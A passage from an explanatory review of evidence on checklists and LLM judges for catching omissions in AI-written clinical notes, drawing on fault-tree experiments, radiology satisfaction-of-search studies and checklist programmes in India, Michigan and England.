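- whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also that nothing important was missing
- whether it answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10
- whether the researchers asked it once, or asked eight times and combined the answers

The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below the clean version, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The best design scored the flawed note lower in 43 per cent of the omission pairs and tied them in 41 per cent, for a total of about 0.63.

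Across the eight designs, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at detecting added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 at detecting omissions, where 0.50 is no better than chance.

A clinic has only one version of each note, so it needs a judge that can flag notes individually. The design with the best paired result flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two designs that gave a yes-or-no answer on completeness flagged 40 to 42 per cent of the notes with an omission, but also about 32 per cent of the clean ones.

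Those figures come from a GPT-family model that ran without reasoning. A Gemini model showed the same imbalance between false and missing content but did better on single notes. When asked one open question about whether a note was supported and complete, it flagged 19.9 per cent of the notes with an omission and 2.1 per cent of the clean ones. The researchers couldn't turn off its reasoning completely, so they can't tell whether the better result came from the model or the reasoning. Either way, the near-total failure of open questions on single notes does not apply to every model and may not last.

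### Remedies that didn't solve the problem

Fox and colleagues tested these three design choices as their first three remedies. Asking about completeness raised both detection and false alarms. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no reduced both. Asking eight times had the smallest effect on the paired measure.

They also changed the wording of a judge that their company, Composo, uses in its own products. Its instructions included the statement that "omissions are NOT errors". The researchers tried deleting this exclusion, and then adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions:

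| Wording | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Exclusion deleted | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Exclusion deleted, instruction added | 25.6% | 12.1% |

The added instruction is a completeness prompt, and it helped. But the judge still missed about three-quarters of the notes with an omission and flagged one in eight clean notes.

The last remedy was software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt after examining its mistakes. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. An earlier search had produced a prompt that instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript and look for each in the note. That prompt performed poorly at first, but the judge had no reasoning budget and a limit on the length of its answer, which left little room to write or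 work through a list.

### How much the list contributes

The researchers' own solution was a pipeline that follows the steps in the penicillin example. A model extracts facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and another call checks whether each fact is present. To find out which part helped, they also gave the ordinary judge a list of facts but still asked it for one overall score. The table shows the paired results on 131 omission pairs from the 47 consultations set aside for testing:

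| What the judge received and returned | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| An open question, one overall score | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| A list of facts, one overall score | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| A list of facts, a verdict on each | 0.786 | Not tested |

Without reasoning, the list raised the result by 0.064, from 0.570 to 0.634, and asking for a closed verdict on each fact raised it by another 0.152. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the total gain. This share is rough because the 0.634 comes from a single run, and the three runs behind the 0.570 ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. The judge's list had also been through an audit that the pipeline's list had not.

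Still, the verdicts on individual items plausibly matter. When the judge had the list but gave one overall score, it used only four scores for all 198 notes. A judge can easily overlook a missing allergy when scoring a note that seems good overall, but it has to assess the allergy separately if it must mark each item "present" or "absent".

A list can be too short. On the full set of pairs, a checklist of about 25 items scored 0.647, hardly better than the best open question, while a list of about 62 facts scored 0.817. But on the 131 test pairs, the 62-fact list did about as well as the pipeline's list of 39 (0.801 against 0.786). Once a list is reasonably complete, extra items seem to add little. The lists came from different prompts, so length may not explain the whole difference.

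### Turning verdicts into a flag

Extra items can also do harm if the decision rule treats them all alike. The method with 62 facts flagged any note that did not fully cover them. Because notes don't include everything in a consultation, it flagged 98.7 per cent of the clean ones.

Using the average instead doesn't work well either. In the pipeline's test, clean notes covered 95.3 per cent of the listed facts and notes with an omission covered 92.9 per cent. One missing fact among about 38 makes little difference to an average, even if the fact is as important as a penicillin allergy.

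The researchers got better results when they flagged a note only if a critical fact was missing. This rule caught 72 of the 293 notes with an omission (24.6 per cent) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 112 without one (2.7 per cent). When they also flagged notes missing a supporting fact, they caught 59.0 per cent of the notes with an omission but wrongly flagged 35.7 per cent of those without one.

They also returned to the rewritten prompt that told the judge to list facts and check them, this time with room to reason. The judge did everything in one call and gave a score out of 10. The researchers ran it three times and flagged a note if at least two of the scores were below 10. These are the results on the full set:

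| Method | Paired result, commissions | Paired result, omissions | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Checklist of about 25 items | 0.74 | 0.65 | 67.7% | 50.9% |
| List of about 62 facts, flag any gap | 0.71 | 0.81 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pipeline, flag any absent critical fact | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call with reasoning, flag below 10 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

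The single call found significantly more of the omissions and cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But its flag is only a number, so a clinician has to compare the whole note with the transcript to find out what is wrong, whereas the pipeline's flag names the missing fact. The pipeline is poor at detecting false statements because an invented symptom doesn't remove any of the listed facts from the note. A clinic using it would need a separate check for false statements.

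The instruction to list facts may not be the reason the single call improved results. A plain question about completeness did just as well on the paired measure when the judge had the same room to reason (0.670 against 0.669 on the test pairs), and Fox and colleagues did not test whether a similar cut-off would work for the plain question.

The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, which tends to make rules look better than they are. The pipeline's rule also depends on the importance grades. A physician on the team regraded ten of the facts that had triggered flags and at first considered only one critical. After a second look with more context, the physician called six critical and agreed that all ten mattered clinically.

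### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods almost always failed when a fact missing from one part of the note was still stated in another. The pipeline flagged none of those 57 notes, and the single call flagged 4. The whole benchmark has 61 such pairs, and in 55 of them the remaining statement was under a different heading.

A note might say nothing about penicillin under "Allergies" but mention in the plan that the doctor avoided amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, because of a rash. A judge that searches the whole note would mark the reaction as present, but a pharmacist who looked only under "Allergies" would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would reveal the misplaced fact, but they have not tested this.

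Whether these cases are omissions depends on the reference standard. A clinic that accepted a fact anywhere in the note would not count them as omissions. Based on the published figures, the detection rate would then rise to about 31 per cent for the pipeline and about 44 per cent for the single call.

### Who built the test and who checked it

The authors sell evaluation tools and designed the pipeline they recommend. Sebastian Fox designed the study, ran the experiments, wrote the paper and carried out the physician checks. The team published its prompts and the judgements on the benchmark, but almost all the human checking came from someone with a stake in the result.

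The physician reviewed ten notes where the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. In six of the ten, the pipeline had named the fact the researchers had removed, so its success on those is unsurprising. An independent clinician checked the severity grades of 12 findings from the team's separate census of commercial scribes and agreed exactly with nine, but did not review any of the judges' output from the benchmark.

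A more basic concern is that the pipeline might do well because it and the benchmark use the same definition of a fact. The team created the benchmark by extracting facts from transcripts, and the pipeline finds omissions the same way, partly with the same models.

Fox and colleagues reply that the method with 62 facts, which used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, did about as well on the paired measure. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one set of prompts or one model. But that method also works from a list of facts in the transcript, so it can't show that clinicians would regard the same missing facts as failures. The researchers acknowledge that no independent clinicians have labelled the benchmark's omissions and call this the study's main unresolved question.

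### What the rates would mean for 1,000 notes

Fox and colleagues' census found a verified omission in 15.4 per cent of notes from commercial scribes. At that rate, 154 of every 1,000 notes would have an omission. At the benchmark's detection rates, the pipeline would catch about 38 of the 154 (0.246 × 154) and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 846 (0.027 × 846). The single call would catch about 57 and wrongly flag about 52.

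This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the flagging rules did not transfer to real scribe output. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from the census, 87 with a verified omission and 174 in which the census had found no errors. Detection roughly doubled, but false alarms rose about eightfold for the pipeline and sevenfold for the single call. Applying both sets of rates to the same 1,000 notes gives very different results:

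| Method and source of the rates | Omissions caught, of 154 | False flags, of 846 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, benchmark | 38 | 23 | 62% |
| Single call, benchmark | 57 | 52 | 52% |
| Pipeline, commercial notes | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Single call, commercial notes | 131 | 374 | 26% |

Real notes leave out more than the benchmark's clean notes, which the researchers had repaired to match their fact lists. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 facts missing from each real note, compared with 1.1 on the benchmark. Some of the apparent false alarms could therefore be real omissions that the census's strict review rejected or missed, so the table may overstate the number of false alarms.

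A clinic could set a new threshold using its own notes. When the researchers did this for the single call, it detected 32.2 per cent of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 5.2 per cent, or about 50 correct flags and 44 false flags per 1,000 notes. They chose the threshold on the same notes they used to measure it, so the call might do worse on new notes. They did not reset the pipeline's rule.

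The pipeline was more reliable at identifying which fact was missing. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those it named a fact that matched the one the census had found. Software matched the facts by comparing words, so the figure is approximate, but it suggests that a clinician following a correct flag would often find the right omission.

### Learning importance from old hospital summaries

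In all of this work, it has been difficult to grade how important each fact is. The clinicians in Savkov's study agreed only moderately. In Fox and colleagues' study, two models graded facts without written guidance, and the agreement between them was 0.177, barely better than chance. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) tried to learn importance from what clinicians had included in past summaries.

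One system uses a model trained on hospital records to predict which sentences a clinician would cover in the summary of a patient's stay. For a new patient, it ranks the sentences in the record and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks each one against the AI-written summary, and the system presents those the summary doesn't cover as possible omissions. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

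Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 hospital stays, without knowing which system had produced them. They also reviewed ten per stay from a system that used a language model to grade importance:

| Source of the 250 candidates | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Importance learned from past summaries | 141 (56.4%) | 71 (28.4%) |
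| Importance graded by a language model | 83 (33.2%) | 17 (6.8%) |

Learning from past summaries clearly produced better candidates in this test. The absolute numbers are less certain, because only half of the 141 convinced both clinicians. Neither clinician had treated the patients, and each candidate came with an AI-written explanation that might have influenced them. The test also didn't include sentences that were trivial or already in the summary, so we can't tell how readily the clinicians would have confirmed a bad candidate. These problems affect both systems, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either total.

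The study measured how many of the suggested omissions were real, but not what share of real omissions the system missed. That would have required clinicians to read entire records, at about 580 sentences per stay. Past summaries are also an imperfect guide to what matters, since the model will learn to ignore anything that clinicians habitually leave out.

### What people do with the list

None of these studies measured how many omissions a person catches with such a list. Savkov and colleagues measured whether clinicians agreed with each other. Fox and colleagues measured what models flagged and did not test human reviewers. The clinicians in Lin and colleagues' study judged suggestions that the system had already selected, and nobody asked them to find other gaps or correct the summary.

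A doctor using the list could do better or worse than the system alone. A doctor who sees "penicillin reaction: absent" next to the patient's own words can correct the note in seconds, and can dismiss a flag about something trivial. But the doctor might also dismiss a correct flag after seeing several wrong ones, or stop looking for gaps that the list doesn't mention. To measure this, researchers could give clinicians some notes with known omissions and some complete ones, give a randomly chosen half of the clinicians the list, and count both the gaps they correct and the complete notes they wrongly mark as incomplete.

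## What a list leaves out

A doctor with a list of missing facts could correct every gap on it and still not find the gaps that nobody listed. The argument for giving reviewers a list depends on four premises:

1. The list covers the omissions that matter.
2. The reviewer carries out each check.
3. Each check tells present from absent.
4. Attention to the listed items does not cost more elsewhere than it gains.

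If all four hold, a reviewer with a list will catch more omissions than one without. None has to hold perfectly. A list that covers only half of the important omissions can still help if reviewers use it well, but they may not realise how much it leaves out.

### Reasons a car won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice that a list of possible problems is incomplete. They used a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

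Some participants saw a pruned tree, from which the researchers had removed three of the six named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". If people allowed for the missing branches, "all other problems" should have absorbed their share. For example, 93 students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5 per cent of failures to the starting system, 14.4 to ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to other problems. Students who saw a tree without the first three should therefore have put about 46.8 per cent under "other". The same researchers give the results in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980):

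| Participants | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | Expected "other" on the pruned tree | Actual "other" on the pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because on the tree that both groups saw, the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "other", compared with about 16 per cent for the students. But only 29 mechanics took part, and even they left most of the missing share out of "other".

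A second study had similar results. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. A reviewer with a short list could make the same mistake and conclude that a document has few ways to go wrong.

These experiments show that people can greatly overestimate a list's coverage even after a warning that it is incomplete. But the participants estimated percentages and didn't search a document, so the results don't show that a list makes reviewers miss more unlisted gaps.

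### Disputed explanations

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations. People may find it harder to think of causes the tree doesn't name (availability). They may assign a cause to the wrong branch, such as by blaming the battery for a faulty starter (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility).

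The results supported availability, and ambiguity added to the problem when the categories were unclear. Russo and Kolzow varied the story that participants heard about the tree but could not trace any of the effect to credibility. Warning reviewers not to trust the list would address credibility but would not bring the missing items to mind.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest instead that people start by giving every category on the page equal probability and then adjust too little. They argue that the earlier explanations can't fully account for this pattern.

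Equal shares can't fully explain the original results either. With four categories, each would start at 25 per cent. A student who started there and moved part of the way towards 46.8 per cent would end up above 25 per cent, but the average was 14.0. The students probably also failed to think of some of the missing causes.

Knowledge of the subject helps under either explanation. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't fully allow for the missing branches. Fox and Clemen also found less bias among people who knew more, though leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible to it.

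### Carrying out the checks

The second and third premises concern items on the list. A completed list is weak evidence that anyone carried out the checks, as the disputes over Ontario's surgical checklists and the unchecked page numbers at *PLOS ONE* suggest.

Reviewers can also do a check and get it wrong. The early-career peer reviewers who used COBPeer flagged almost every paper for its reporting of harms. A vague item can instead lead a reviewer to miss an omission. If a list asks whether a note covers "follow-up", a reviewer may mark it as present because the doctor promised to ring, and not notice that the date is missing.

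### Attention to everything else

Radiologists sometimes miss one abnormality because they have found another, a problem called satisfaction of search. According to AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, experimenters identify it when a reader finds an abnormality in an image but misses the same abnormality when another is added. A checklist might seem like a remedy because it prompts the reader to keep looking.

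The idea of testing a checklist came from an experiment that Berbaum, Franken and colleagues reported in *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*. Twenty radiologists examined 58 chest X-rays twice, once with a simulated nodule (a small round spot) added and once without, and described aloud where they were looking. Unexpectedly, the added nodule didn't make them miss more of the other abnormalities. The researchers wondered whether describing the search had led each radiologist to develop an informal checklist.

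In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (2006), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues then gave 20 readers a formal checklist and 57 of the X-rays. Again, the added nodule did not measurably affect how well readers detected the other abnormalities. But their average accuracy was only 0.68, compared with 0.75 in the experiment with spoken descriptions (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers concluded that the results did not justify recommending a checklist to prevent satisfaction of search.

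They suggested that talking worked better because it fitted each reader's own way of searching. But the comparison was between two separate experiments, and neither group read the X-rays silently without a list, so the result doesn't show that the checklist was worse than ordinary reading.

The checklist was also awkward to use because readers had to look away from the image. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues avoided this by using a spoken checklist in *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*. Adding a nodule still made readers much more reluctant to report other abnormalities. The researchers concluded that the list helped to organise the search, particularly for students, but did not reduce this reluctance.

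Another experiment suggests why. Berbaum and Krupinski, in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, found that an added nodule made readers demand stronger evidence before reporting anything else. It did not shorten the time they spent on an image or make them less able to distinguish normal from abnormal. A list that directs readers to each part of the lungs wouldn't necessarily change how much evidence they demand. A reviewer who has just found a missing allergy might similarly become less willing to report a missing follow-up date, although nobody appears to have tested this with notes.

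The evidence from diagnosis is more reassuring. Kämmer and colleagues report that when the medical students in Berlin had a list without the right diagnosis, they still wrote down the right one in 66 per cent of cases. That was nearly as often as students told only to consider alternatives, although those with the incomplete list chose it less often as their final diagnosis. If the incomplete list did any harm, it was mostly when students chose between possible diagnoses rather than when they were thinking of them.

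Lists can also work well when the thing under review always has the same parts. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, cites several studies by Sibbald and colleagues in which a checklist of features reduced errors in reading electrocardiograms. The effects of other checklists of this kind were often small or limited to some clinicians. A good list can cover nearly everything in an electrocardiogram because the features to examine are fairly fixed, whereas a telephone consultation can contain almost anything.

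Software inspection experiments provide little direct evidence on whether checklist users miss more of the defects outside their list, because most report only the total number of defects found. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers found about 35 per cent of defects with a checklist and 43 per cent without one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the totals don't separate defects the checklist covered from those it didn't.

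Porter, Votta and Basili made a similar distinction and found that readers assigned one class of defect got better at finding it without getting worse at finding others. But those readers followed detailed scenarios, not a checklist. The Brazilian students who read the parking-garage document from a particular perspective found more omissions but only about half as many contradictions, which looks more like a trade-off.

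### How much coverage is enough

A simple formula combines the premises:

share caught = c × d + (1 − c) × u

Here c is the list's coverage, d is the detection rate for listed omissions, and u is the detection rate for unlisted ones. Adherence and the accuracy of the checks affect d, and narrowed attention lowers u.

In an invented example, a batch of notes has 100 important omissions and the list covers 60 of them (c = 0.6). A reviewer using the list catches 70 per cent of the listed omissions (d = 0.7), which is 42, and 15 per cent of the other 40 (u = 0.15), which is 6. The reviewer catches 48 of the 100 in total, or 0.48. If the same reviewer would catch 30 without a list, the list is a clear improvement.

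Now suppose the reviewer carries out only half of the checks and catches nothing through the others. Then d falls to 0.35, and the reviewer catches 21 listed omissions and 6 unlisted ones, 27 in total. Using the list is then slightly worse than using no list, even though its contents are the same.

To find the coverage at which a list makes no difference, set the share caught equal to the unaided rate, b:

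c × d + (1 − c) × u = b

u + c × (d − u) = b

c = (b − u) / (d − u)

With the values above (b = 0.30 and u = 0.15), the coverage needed depends heavily on how well reviewers use the list:

| Detection of listed omissions (d) | Coverage needed to match unaided review |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 27% |
| 0.50 | 43% |
| 0.35 | 75% |
| 0.25 | Impossible, because even full coverage catches only 25% |

The same formula puts the break-even point for the list of diagnoses in the Berlin experiment at (0.49 − 0.43) / (0.75 − 0.43), or 19 per cent of cases. This compares students given the list with students given no help. It may be fairer to compare them with students told to consider alternatives, which raises the break-even point to about 31 per cent.

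An automated system that looks only for listed facts has a u of zero, since it cannot find anything else. With a d of 0.7, it would need 43 per cent coverage to match a reviewer who catches 30 per cent unaided.

A u lower than b does not necessarily mean that attention has narrowed, because lists tend to contain familiar problems, which reviewers may find more easily anyway. If the reviewer in the example would catch 40 per cent of the listed omissions and 15 per cent of the others without help, the unaided total would still be 30, and the list would not have reduced how many unlisted omissions the reviewer caught. To measure narrowed attention, researchers have to compare how often people find the same unlisted omissions with and without the list.

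The formula also gives every omission equal weight and does not include false alarms. A list could catch more omissions overall but miss the one that harms a patient, so a clinic may want to calculate the result separately for critical omissions.

### Where the items come from

A list's coverage depends on what its author used to write it. Each starting point has gaps that it cannot reveal:

| Items drawn from | Gaps the list cannot contain | Example from the chest-infection note |
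|---|---|---|
| The output | Anything the output leaves out | All four gaps |
| The source | Anything the document needs but the source lacks | The follow-up date and the drug interaction |
| The request | Anything the requester didn't ask for | The drug interaction, unless the clinic asked about interactions |
| Past failures | New kinds of gap, and old ones that nobody noticed | The drug interaction, if nobody has caught that mistake before |

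A list drawn from the output is the least useful for finding omissions. Suppose a model reads the chest-infection note, lists its facts and checks that the note contains each one. The list would include the cough, the infection, the two drugs and the promised call. The clinic would see every item ticked, because the model took each one from the note, but the list could not reveal that the note omits the penicillin allergy.

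Such a list can still help find errors of commission, because a reviewer can check each statement in the note against the recording. But even if the recording supports every statement, the note may be incomplete.

A list drawn from the transcript can still leave out the same things as the note. If the same model writes both, it might omit the patient's remark about penicillin both times, even if it writes the list without seeing the note.

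A reader using both the clinic's own form and a carefully worded list drawn from the source could find every gap in the note except the missing drug interaction.

Past failures are a useful source of checklist items because the same mistakes often recur. Fagan's teams wrote their questions from errors that earlier inspections had found, so a team that repeatedly missed one kind of omission would have had no reason to add a question about it.

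### Looking beyond the list

Reviewers can guard against narrowed attention by reading the document freely and writing down any gaps before they work through the list. This is similar to the do-then-confirm procedure in a cockpit. Reading freely first also lets reviewers search in their own way, which Berbaum and colleagues thought might explain why talking aloud worked better than a checklist.

Reviewers can read freely first and still follow the advice to settle the criteria before seeing the output, as long as someone writes the list beforehand and the reviewer opens it after the first reading. A bigger worry than the timing is that reviewers who know a list is coming may read less carefully the first time.

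Another option is to have a second person read without the list. The fair comparison is with other pairs, since any second reader will probably find something. Suppose an unaided reader catches 30 per cent of both listed and unlisted omissions, a reader with the list catches 70 and 15 per cent as before, and each reader's misses are independent of the other's. The expected results for the same 100 omissions are:

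| Readers | Listed omissions caught, of 60 | Unlisted omissions caught, of 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two without the list | 30.6 | 20.4 | 51.0 |
| One with and one without | 47.4 | 16.2 | 63.6 |
| Two with the list | 54.6 | 11.1 | 65.7 |

The mixed pair catches more unlisted omissions than the pair who both use the list, but slightly fewer overall. The difference in totals probably overstates the advantage of both using the list, because people using the same list are likely to misunderstand the same items. A clinic that already has a good list for routine gaps may prefer the mixed pair, since its list is least likely to catch unusual omissions. One person who reads freely and then uses the list would probably do worse than the mixed pair, because someone who overlooks a remark once may well overlook it again.

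The third option is to add an item whenever someone discovers an omission that reviewers missed. This increases coverage if the same kind of gap is likely to recur. But *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024), a guide to reviewing code, warns that teams commonly keep adding items without removing old ones until the list is too large to use.

In the invented example, suppose new items raise the list's coverage from 60 to 70 per cent, but the longer list lowers detection of listed omissions from 70 to 60 per cent. The share of all omissions caught then falls from 48 to 46.5 per cent. Adding the items helps only if detection of listed omissions stays above about 62 per cent.

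*Effective Technical Reviews* recommends splitting a long list into smaller ones for different parts of a program, and choosing a short list that fits the risks of each review. A clinic could do the same by using its prescribing checks only for notes that record a new drug. It could also replace several narrow items, such as one about clarithromycin and simvastatin, with the broader question "Does the new drug interact with any current medicine?" But a receptionist could answer the narrow item by looking for two names, while the broader one needs a pharmacist or a reliable database of interactions.

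## Whether the benefit fades with routine use

A clinic that introduces a checklist for AI-written notes might find that reviewers catch more omissions in the first month and then fewer each month after that. "Fading" is a natural word for this, but it covers at least four different problems:

| What happens | How it might look in a clinic | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers stop using the list | Nobody opens the form | A count of how often they open it |
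| Reviewers tick items without checking them | "Allergies" has a tick, but nobody looked for allergies in the note | A comparison of the ticks with what reviewers did |
| Reviewers check but notice less | A reviewer looks, expects to see the allergies and doesn't register that they are missing | Notes with known omissions, given to reviewers at intervals |
| The early gain came from something else | A trainer sat with the reviewers for the first month, or the novelty made everyone careful | A comparison group, and measurements after the training ends |

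A clinic needs to know whether its reviewers can't find the form or are ticking it without reading it, because retraining won't fix the first problem and a clearer form won't fix the second. Skipping checks can have a large effect. In the invented example in the previous section, a reviewer who carried out only half of the checks caught slightly fewer omissions than they would have with no list.

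### Coaching for birth attendants in India

The BetterBirth trial in Uttar Pradesh measured what staff did during a checklist programme and after its support ended. The trial, reported in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017), compared 60 matched pairs of health facilities, with one facility in each pair randomly chosen to receive the programme. The checklist covers 28 practices that protect mothers and babies, such as washing hands and measuring blood pressure.

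The facilities received extensive coaching along with the checklist. Over eight months, a nurse trained as a coach made about 42 day-long visits to each facility, twice a week at first and monthly by the end. The coaches encouraged staff to use the checklist and helped them work out what was preventing good care. A second coach worked with the managers, and each facility chose a staff member to promote the checklist. The programme did not provide clinical training, money or supplies other than copies of the checklist.

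Independent observers watched births at 15 of the pairs, two months after the programme began and again at 12 months, when coaching had been over for four months. They counted how many of 18 practices staff carried out:

| Measure | At 2 months | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Practices carried out, with the programme | 73% | 62% |
| Practices carried out, without it | 42% | 44% |
| Births where staff used the checklist at admission | 56.8% | 17.4% |
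| Births where staff used it within an hour of delivery | 74.3% | 35.1% |

(The last two rows cover only the facilities with the programme.)

The programme's advantage shrank from 31 percentage points to 18, while use of the checklist at admission fell much further, to less than a third of its earlier level. Staff had apparently learned some of the practices well enough to continue them without the list. Other practices declined more; the share of women who received oxytocin, a drug that reduces bleeding, soon after delivery fell from 79.5 to 53.9 per cent.

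Semrau and colleagues suggest that staff may have run out of copies, lost enthusiasm or believed they already knew the items. The figures don't show which of these reasons applied. They also don't show when the decline began, since the observers made no measurements between the two dates and the visits had become less frequent long before they stopped.

Some of the improvement also depended on having a coach present. *Improving Adherence to Essential Birth Practices Using the WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist* reports that, by the last month of coaching, staff carried out 35 of 39 practices more than 90 per cent of the time when a coach was present. But when independent observers watched a subset of these practices after two months of coaching, adherence averaged 24 percentage points lower without a coach than with one. A clinic that measured its reviewers only during training sessions could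 mistake supervised performance for a new habit.

The improvement in practices did not lead to better results for patients. Among about 157,000 births, 15.1 per cent with the programme and 15.3 per cent without it ended in a death or a serious complication for the mother within a week. The relative risk was 0.99 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.83 to 1.18), which does not rule out the 15 per cent reduction the researchers had hoped to detect.

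Fading does not explain this result well, because Semrau and colleagues found no difference between the groups even during intensive coaching. They point instead to practices that stayed rare, such as hand hygiene, which reached only 35 per cent, and to problems the checklist could not fix, including gaps in technical skill. For example, staff measured blood pressure more often but did not give more magnesium sulfate, the treatment for a dangerous complication of high blood pressure in pregnancy.

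### Low infection rates in Michigan

The usual example of a checklist whose benefit lasted comes from a programme in Michigan's intensive care units. The programme aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes that doctors insert into a large vein. The checklist has five steps: wash hands, cover the patient and staff with sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid inserting the line in the groin where possible, and remove lines that patients no longer need.

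Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues (2010), in *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, followed the units for three years:

| Time after the programme started | Mean infections per 1,000 days of line use | Median | Rate relative to baseline, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0–3 months | 2.3 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 16–18 months | 1.3 | 0 | 0.38 |
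| 34–36 months | 1.1 | 0 | 0.34 |

The fall in the mean exaggerates the improvement in a typical unit because a few units started with extremely high rates. The adjusted figures still show a reduction of about two-thirds that lasted into the third year. Of the 103 original units, 13 left before the second half of the study because they did not want to pay a fee, but their earlier infection rates had been similar to those of the units that stayed. The result was also similar in the 43 units that reported data throughout.

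Infections stayed rare, but these figures don't show whether staff kept using the checklist. Pronovost and colleagues had no money to measure whether units followed the programme, although nearly all the units said informally that they did. Staff might have learned the five steps and stopped looking at the list, as some birth attendants in India seem to have done. Some units may also have adopted new dressings or catheters that resist infection, which the researchers did not track.

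Most of the support continued as well. Each unit had to form a team with a senior executive, plus a doctor and a nurse who could each spend a fifth of their time on the project. After the first 18 months, the teams had instructions to teach the method to new staff, collect infection figures every month and report them to the people responsible. In the first year, an insurer paid hospitals for submitting data. Later payments depended on the statewide infection rate.

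The Michigan checklist came with continuing feedback, while the later observations in India were made after intensive support had ended. The contrast suggests that support helps a benefit last, but it can't prove this because the two programmes differed in almost every other way and the Michigan study had no comparison group.

People often give the checklist too much of the credit. In their Michigan study of central lines, Pronovost and colleagues tested much more than a checklist, and they measured infections, not deaths. Yet in the Longwoods article defending surgical checklists, Taylor and his co-authors say that Michigan proved "a simple checklist" could reduce deaths after a line is inserted.

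### The English attempt to match it

Between 2009 and 2011, more than 200 intensive care units in England joined the *Matching Michigan* programme. By the end, the adult units reported 1.48 infections per 1,000 days of line use, close to Michigan's rate of 1.4 after its first 18 months. The programme looks successful on those figures alone.

But the units had joined in stages, which allowed a better comparison. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) point out in *Explaining Matching Michigan* that infection rates were falling just as fast in units still waiting to join. Infections that patients had caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were also falling at the same rate. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from changes already under way in English hospitals.

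Changes in reporting may also have contributed. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. The Michigan project asked for figures from infection-control staff independent of the units, whereas English units chose their own method.

To find out what had happened on the wards, Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units and interviewed 98 members of staff. Of the 17 units in the programme, one transformed the way it worked, five strengthened efforts they had already begun, and 11 changed little. (One of the researchers had helped to lead the programme, which makes this a fairly candid account.)

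The technical steps were almost the same as Michigan's, but they were already familiar in England, where the Department of Health had been promoting them since 2007. The programme's main addition was to recommend hats and masks. It also did less to bring teams together. Michigan's teams began with six weeks of weekly conference calls and then met every six months, usually overnight. The English teams attended two training events, and few people joined the online sessions that followed. Many staff saw the programme as one more order from the government, and one consultant said it "was dumped on top of us from above."

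Michigan's result could still be real, since Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. The English result is better evidence that giving people a list they already know, with little else, adds little. It also shows how a clinic could mistake a general improvement for an effect of its checklist. If an AI scribe's maker released a better version in the month the clinic introduced a checklist, fewer omissions would reach the record even if nobody used the list.

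### Ticks compared with recordings

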